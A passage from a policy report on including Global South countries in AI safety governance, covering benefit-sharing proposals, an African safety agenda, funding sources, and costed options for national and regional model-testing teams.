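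Other countries don't take part in the talks between the United States and China, but they could gain more from them than from a meeting they attend, because nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. If the two governments agreed that their developers must secure a dangerous model against theft, for example, people in Kenya and Brazil would be safer too. But neither government has much reason to raise a failure that occurs only in Swahili. Australia also wouldn't have learned of the Medicare breach through an incident channel between Washington and Beijing unless one of them chose to pass the warning on.

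### Cases where wider membership changed something

The clearest example is the institutes' joint test of chatbots in ten languages, in which Kenyans judged the Swahili answers. A member of the UN panel told the Geneva session that the test gave richer evidence than any country could produce alone. Kenya's membership therefore improved the test, but the Kenyan testers didn't choose the models or the measures, and there is no sign that a developer fixed a model because of the Swahili results.

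TukaBench shows that researchers can also test African languages without belonging to the network. The network can add a more direct way to reach developers, since the British and American institutes already test some models before release. A Kenyan finding that reached a developer through one of these institutes would be strong evidence that membership matters.

The New Delhi summit may have had some effect on developers. Major companies agreed there to share usage data and develop multilingual tests, though so far this is only a promise. India had more reason to press for such an agreement than the earlier hosts, Britain, South Korea and France, because Indians use many languages that developers test poorly.

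Countries have often endorsed AI standards that others had already written. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process with its G7 partners, including a voluntary code of conduct for developers. About 70 countries and regions, some of them in the Global South, have since endorsed its principles. Their support may encourage companies to follow the code, but it doesn't show that any of these countries or regions influenced its text.

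Japan is also comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, and is working most closely with Singapore. A Japanese government adviser said the two frameworks were far more alike than different, and that social or cultural differences explained most of the gaps. This work could lead to a revised standard, but he mentioned no revision so far. There is therefore much stronger evidence that wider membership has improved a test than that it has changed a standard or a developer's conduct.

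### Legitimacy, local knowledge and speed

One argument for including more countries is that people who live with the consequences of a technology should have some part in governing it, even if experts elsewhere would make the same decisions. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that a handful of large economies can't decide alone how AI is governed. The argument for inclusion is a good reason to let Pakistan help write a standard that Pakistani hospitals will have to follow. It is weaker when 193 governments would be deciding how a laboratory should test whether a model can help with biological weapons, because most of them have few people who could judge which tests are adequate.

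Governments also don't always represent the people most affected. Just after the Dialogue, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped to unveil. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but none from universities or civil society. Critics objected to this absence, saying that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear about harm.

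Local knowledge is easier to defend on practical grounds as a reason to give more countries a say. Latvia's delegate told the safety session that a team collecting text for an open European model had filtered out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network. Latvia had no channel for warning other developers, who could have trained their models on the same articles without noticing. A shared warning system would help those developers even if they didn't care about legitimacy.

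The main drawback of wide membership is delay. Suppose a new safety rule needs everyone's agreement and each government independently has a 98% chance of accepting it. Ten governments would all agree about 82% of the time, but 193 would all agree about 2% of the time. Real governments negotiate in blocs, which improves the odds, and the General Assembly can decide by majority vote. The Assembly adopted the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, but it placed no duties on developers.

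Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among all 193 members "almost impossible". She thought smaller groups of countries could act without waiting for it, as they have on climate change and human rights (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

Small groups can be slow too. The ten members of the institutes' network took about 20 months to complete their first guidance. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that it is too early to consolidate AI governance in one place, and that many separate efforts can adapt better to a fast-changing technology. But separate efforts also left out 118 countries, so this approach needs a way for those countries to join before others have settled the text.

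Enforcement is a harder problem for international bodies than speed. Neither the UN bodies nor the institutes' network can fine a developer or stop a release. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, got two of Anthropic's models shut off with a single order. A country that wants to change a developer's behaviour may therefore get further by passing a law for its own market or persuading the US government than by winning support at the UN.

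Weather forecasting shows that cooperation among many countries can work without much enforcement. The head of the World Meteorological Organization told the safety session that countries have exchanged weather data for more than 150 years, and that anyone can check a forecast against what happened. Each country also has local measurements that the others need, so even a poor one has something to offer. In AI, a few companies have the models and most countries have much less to trade, though they can offer native speakers of their languages. This helps explain why Kenya had more influence over a Swahili test than over anything else the network does.

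## Ways to build safety capacity in more countries

Most countries have people who could judge a chatbot's answers in local languages. To run their own tests, these countries also need engineers, money, permission from developers, and officials with the power to act on the results. Proposals to provide these differ in what they would transfer, who would pay and who would decide. So far they have led to a few grants, courses and research projects.

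### Sharing AI's gains without spreading its dangers

The broadest proposal is benefit sharing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, define it as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Their framework, published by an Oxford research group, has three pillars:

- redistribution of economic gains, for example through a fund that receives part of AI companies' profits;
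- technology transfer and capacity building, such as computing power, models and training;
- non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

Technology transfer can conflict with non-proliferation. A team in Accra that learns to retrain an open-weight model to refuse more harmful requests in Twi also learns how to make it refuse fewer. According to *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper from the British research centre GovAI, this kind of dual use is one reason countries with frontier developers restrict access.

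The framework's definition makes safety a condition of access. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) lists some ways to apply that condition, including licences with safeguards, supervised spaces for experiments, and patent pools, which have helped more people get life-saving medicines. These suggestions came from a workshop that contributed to the framework.

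Licences work best when the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the Oxford group also wants countries to commit to open-weight models, and a licence can't stop someone from removing a downloaded model's safeguards. For those models, the only reliable safety measure is deciding before release whether the model is too dangerous to publish.

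GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. Money doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities, and access to a hosted model spreads them less than chips do, but chips make a country more independent of foreign companies. GovAI suggests starting with the low-risk forms. Much safety capacity is low-risk to share, since a set of test questions in Hausa or a salary for someone to judge the answers gives little help to criminals. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon are riskier to share.

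Whoever supplies the technology is also likely to set the conditions for receiving it. ICT4Peace (2026) points to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which combined restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* considers admitting countries to a shared AI project only if they join a governance regime. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes a similar plan, "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition probably led by the United States would share benefits with its members to compensate them for the burden of safety rules.

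Two of the framework's Oxford authors want arrangements that depend less on the United States or China, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 for enforceable guarantees of lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. Such a guarantee could have protected foreign users when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5, but only if the United States had accepted limits on its export controls.

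Access also achieves little if nobody can use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that a project to spread AI's benefits would need to invest in education, infrastructure and local businesses, at substantial cost.

### A research network in the Global South

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa founded the network with Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and International Innovation Corps, according to the South African centre's *GCG Annual Report* (2026). Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil-society groups see failures that laboratory tests miss.

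She announced five projects for the first year, according to Digital Watch:

- tests of AI models in several languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in incident reports;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, applied to AI's effects on jobs;
- a study of whether generative AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The buying guidelines could have the most direct effect, because a ministry can refuse to buy an untested system without waiting for a new law. Such a rule might have stopped Kenya's health-premium model if officials had followed it.

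At the launch, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, suggested that the network publish a Global South AI safety report. The network announced one in May, and Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026) says the network aims to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate co-chair the project, and its advisory panel is drawn from across the "majority world". The network has also asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to support independent evaluation instead of relying on companies' reports about themselves.

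The network's funding is less clear than its plans. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission promised "all necessary support", which does not specify an amount. The Global Center on AI Governance has grants from the Canadian and British governments and has worked with Google and Meta, whose models the network may need to criticise. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a founding partner, warned that several safety networks were starting at once and should coordinate rather than compete.

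### The African five-point plan

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes five measures. Some have already started in a small way.

| Proposal | What it involves | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Policy based on human rights | Legal safeguards and a say for affected communities | Data-protection laws in 36 countries |
| African AI Safety Institute | Testing models, researching African risks and helping regulators | A research hub run with the University of Cape Town |
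| Public understanding of AI | School lessons, online courses and awareness campaigns | A free online course with over 1,000 registrants |
| Early warnings, with tests in more than 25 languages | Finding deepfakes and organised disinformation as they spread | Separate research tests in up to ten languages |
| Yearly African Union forum | Shared rules, a report on risks and joint negotiation with technology companies | A call for a yearly conference in the African Union's AI strategy |

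The agenda proposes that companies and non-profit organisations fund the measures, but it doesn't estimate the cost of any of them. The African Union would run the forum for at least ten years. Joint negotiation could help countries with few paying customers, since a company may find it easier to ignore Malawi than the whole continent.

The early-warning system needs the most care. Software that scans social media, messages and radio in Oromo or Swahili for incitement to violence could also help a government find critics, so who runs it matters as much as how well it works.

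The research hub in Cape Town is the closest thing yet to the proposed institute. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's foreign ministry fund it through a multi-year grant, so it does not answer to African governments.

### Whether trained people stay

The Global Center on AI Governance, which has 13 staff, also runs certificate courses with three South African universities. It paid for five African women to attend the Cape Town course on AI ethics and policy. The centre coordinates a network of policymakers from five African countries, India and Indonesia. Its courses mainly teach governance, ethics and economics, so they will probably train more people to write AI policy than to test models. The figure of 1,000 for the free course is the number of registrations, so it doesn't show how many people finished the course or where they now work.

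Technical training also exists at Makerere University in Uganda, where Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende leads a laboratory that helps strengthen a network of AI research laboratories across Africa, according to IDRC.

One objection to such training is that the best graduates will leave for London or San Francisco. There is some evidence for this. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* says that diaspora experts, universities and civil society do much of the research and policy work on AI safety in Africa. Four of its 25 authors listed a European university as their affiliation.

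But emigrants can still contribute at home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, one of those four, is chief scientist of a research centre in Luxembourg, and is also a partner in IDRC's African AI programme and a member of the UN's scientific panel.

A programme can also leave a country better off even if most of its graduates emigrate. Suppose a country has five people who can test models, and a course trains 50 more. If 35 of the graduates emigrate, the 15 who stay bring the total to 20. The course would backfire only if it led existing testers to leave, or used money that would have done more good elsewhere.

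China kept a growing share of its leading AI researchers as its own industry created more jobs. A training programme that offers paid posts at home should therefore lose fewer people to other countries than one that offers only a certificate.

### Who pays now

The largest programme with published figures is AI for Development (AI4D), which IDRC's *AI and digital governance* describes as a five-year partnership between IDRC and Britain's foreign ministry. Granted AI's *AI Grants for the Global South*, a page on a grant-finding site, puts AI4D's commitments at more than C$100 million. That money covers much more than safety testing, including work on AI's economic effects and local computing. A wider group of funders, the AI4D Collaborative, reports committing more than US$100 million, which may include some of the same money.

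Other funds are much smaller. An alliance that includes Community Jameel, J-PAL and Google.org has $3.7 million to study AI's benefits and harms in Africa and Asia, according to allAfrica's *A $3.7m Initiative Launches to Advance Ethical Ai in Africa and Asia*. The Volkswagen Foundation has given €1.87 million over four years to a project on African perspectives in AI governance, according to Digital Constitutionalism Network's *Congratulations to DCN Members Redeker, Dinika, Spiniello and EL Qochairi* (2026).

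The fund that organisations in the Global South control most is one of the smallest. Africa Eye Report's *Global South Alliance Launches Fund to Support Research on Datafication and Democracy* describes a fund of just over $72,000 for research and advocacy in 2026. Groups in Brazil, India and Africa chose the winners from more than 80 proposals, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Datafication and Democracy Fund awards new round of Global South projects*. An equal split among 80 proposals would have given each about $900.

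A UN fund for AI capacity, which the UN's advisory body proposed in 2024, could give recipient countries more say over larger sums. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue also create shared capacity to test frontier models, with common risk categories and rules on what developers must disclose. But the Dialogue's first meeting didn't oblige anyone to pay for either proposal.

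### Whether safety spending helps adoption

Governments might themselves pay for testing if it helped people adopt AI. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* that safety spending helps adoption because it prevents expensive failures, makes people more willing to use a technology, and attracts investors who want predictable rules.

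Wiaterek and colleagues' evidence is strongest on preventing losses. In 2022, a ransomware attack hit more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica and cost about 2.4% of the country's yearly economic output. They also cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a case of ignoring local risks. Both cases support checking a technology before relying on it, although neither involved AI.

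Another of their figures can't be right. They report that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Africa's combined GDP was around $2.7 trillion, so $4.12 billion is about 0.15% of it.

The claim about adoption rests mainly on M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service. Wiaterek and colleagues credit its security and institutional backing for its popularity, but it was also a convenient way to send money. Podar, Baffour and colleagues report in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households out of poverty while exposing people to new kinds of fraud and unclear prices. M-PESA therefore spread widely despite some serious safety problems.

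Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high in Global Majority countries. If so, distrust may not be holding adoption back. At the New Delhi launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said companies face "no penalty of not being safe", which suggests the market doesn't yet reward safety much.

To find out whether publishing safety results speeds up adoption, a health ministry could release a chatbot's local results in some districts but not others and compare how many people use it. Until someone does this, avoiding losses is a better reason to pay for safety testing than faster adoption.

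### What a ten-person testing team would cost

Suppose a government wants to test five commercial models in three local languages every three months. It hires a director, four engineers, three language specialists, an expert on local law and fraud, and someone to deal with developers and regulators. The team also tests each model in English to see whether its safeguards are weaker in the local languages.

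| Item | Assumptions | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten staff | $40,000 each, including taxes and benefits | Guess, as pay varies widely | $400,000 |
| Writing and translating prompts | 3,000 prompts, 30 minutes each, $10 an hour | Guess | $15,000 |
| Native-speaker judges | 4,000 hours at $10 an hour | Three people judge 500 answers per model and language each quarter, at two minutes an answer; pay is a guess | $40,000 |
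| Chatbot tests | 240,000 answers, with automatic grading | Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2; lengths are guesses | $21,000 |
| Agent tests | 12,000 tasks at $2 each | About as many tasks per language as the governments' joint test; same prices, guessed lengths | $24,000 |
| Rented chips for open-weight models | Four GPUs for 2,000 hours each, at $2 an hour | Assumed rental price and use | $16,000 |
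| Office, equipment, travel and administration | 15% of the other costs | Guess | $77,000 |
| Total | | | $593,000 |

The 240,000 answers a year come from 1,000 prompts in four languages, put to five models three times each quarter. Each answer uses 600 tokens of input and 1,400 of output, with extra allowed for languages that models split into more tokens. The automatic grader uses another 2,500 tokens of input and 200 of output. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, each answer costs about 9 cents. In the agent tests, each task has 20 steps and uses a total of 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens.

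Staff make up about two-thirds of the team's total cost, and API access to the models makes up less than a tenth. The team would cost about $363,000 a year if average pay were $20,000, and about $1.05 million if it were $80,000. Tripling model use would add only about $100,000.

Typical grants would cover only part of the team's cost. According to Granted AI, a recent AI4D call offered up to CA$1 million over three years. At an assumed exchange rate of 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, that is about US$240,000 a year, or 40% of the cost. A 2026 call for African research groups offered each institution up to CA$300,000 for projects of up to three years, according to ICTworks. Spread over three years, that would cover about 12% of the cost.

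The AI4D programme's CA$100 million, spread evenly over five years, could fund about 24 such teams if it paid for nothing else. So the money for a few teams already exists, but funders would have to give larger grants or combine several smaller ones.

The budget has no line for special access because developers don't sell it at a set price. An ordinary paid account is enough for most of these tests, but the team would need each developer's written permission to send thousands of harmful requests. It would also need a named contact at each developer to receive reports of failures and say whether they had been fixed. Without that contact, the team could still warn local hospitals and banks, but it might never get a faulty model repaired.

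### One regional institute or many national ones

Most African countries could not easily find ten such people, even if they had the money. Orembo thinks building an advanced testing institute in each of Africa's 54 countries is unrealistic, and proposes a regional one that works through the African Union. In January 2025, Podar and colleagues, a group of young activists, asked rich countries to study how to set up safety institutes in the Global South, with plans for implementation within two years. Eighteen months later, Kenya was still the only lower- or middle-income country in the international network of institutes.

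With the same prices, a regional institute of 60 people could test models in 25 African languages.

| | One regional institute | 54 national teams |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | About $3.6 million | About $32 million |
| Staff | 60 | 540 |
| Talks with developers | One set, for a large combined market | 54 sets, many for small markets |
| Power over local systems | Only what governments give it | Direct, if part of a national regulator |

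Staffing is the biggest problem with the national option. It would need 540 people, almost as many as the roughly 600 who did technical work at specialist AI safety organisations worldwide in 2025. National teams would also repeat one another's work. For example, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could each pay to test the same model in Swahili.

A regional institute might focus on the languages with the most speakers or customers and neglect the rest. African governments might also be reluctant to fund an institute that examines their own surveillance systems.

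Africa's size as a market would not guarantee it access to new models. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) points out that the British and American institutes get information more directly because frontier companies operate in their countries. Even the EU, a much richer market than Africa, could not test Mythos Preview at its launch.

National authority matters most for systems that the government itself buys. An institute in Addis Ababa could show that a health model overcharges poor Kenyans, but only Kenyan authorities could stop their government from using it.

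Combining the two options could work better than either alone. The African Union could run the regional institute, and each country could employ two people to report local failures, receive the test results and advise its regulators. At the same average pay and overheads, those 108 people would cost about $5 million a year, bringing the total to $8.6 million, just over a quarter of the cost of 54 full teams. The national staff would need a legal right to delay a purchase, because expert warnings alone did not stop Kenya's health-premium model.
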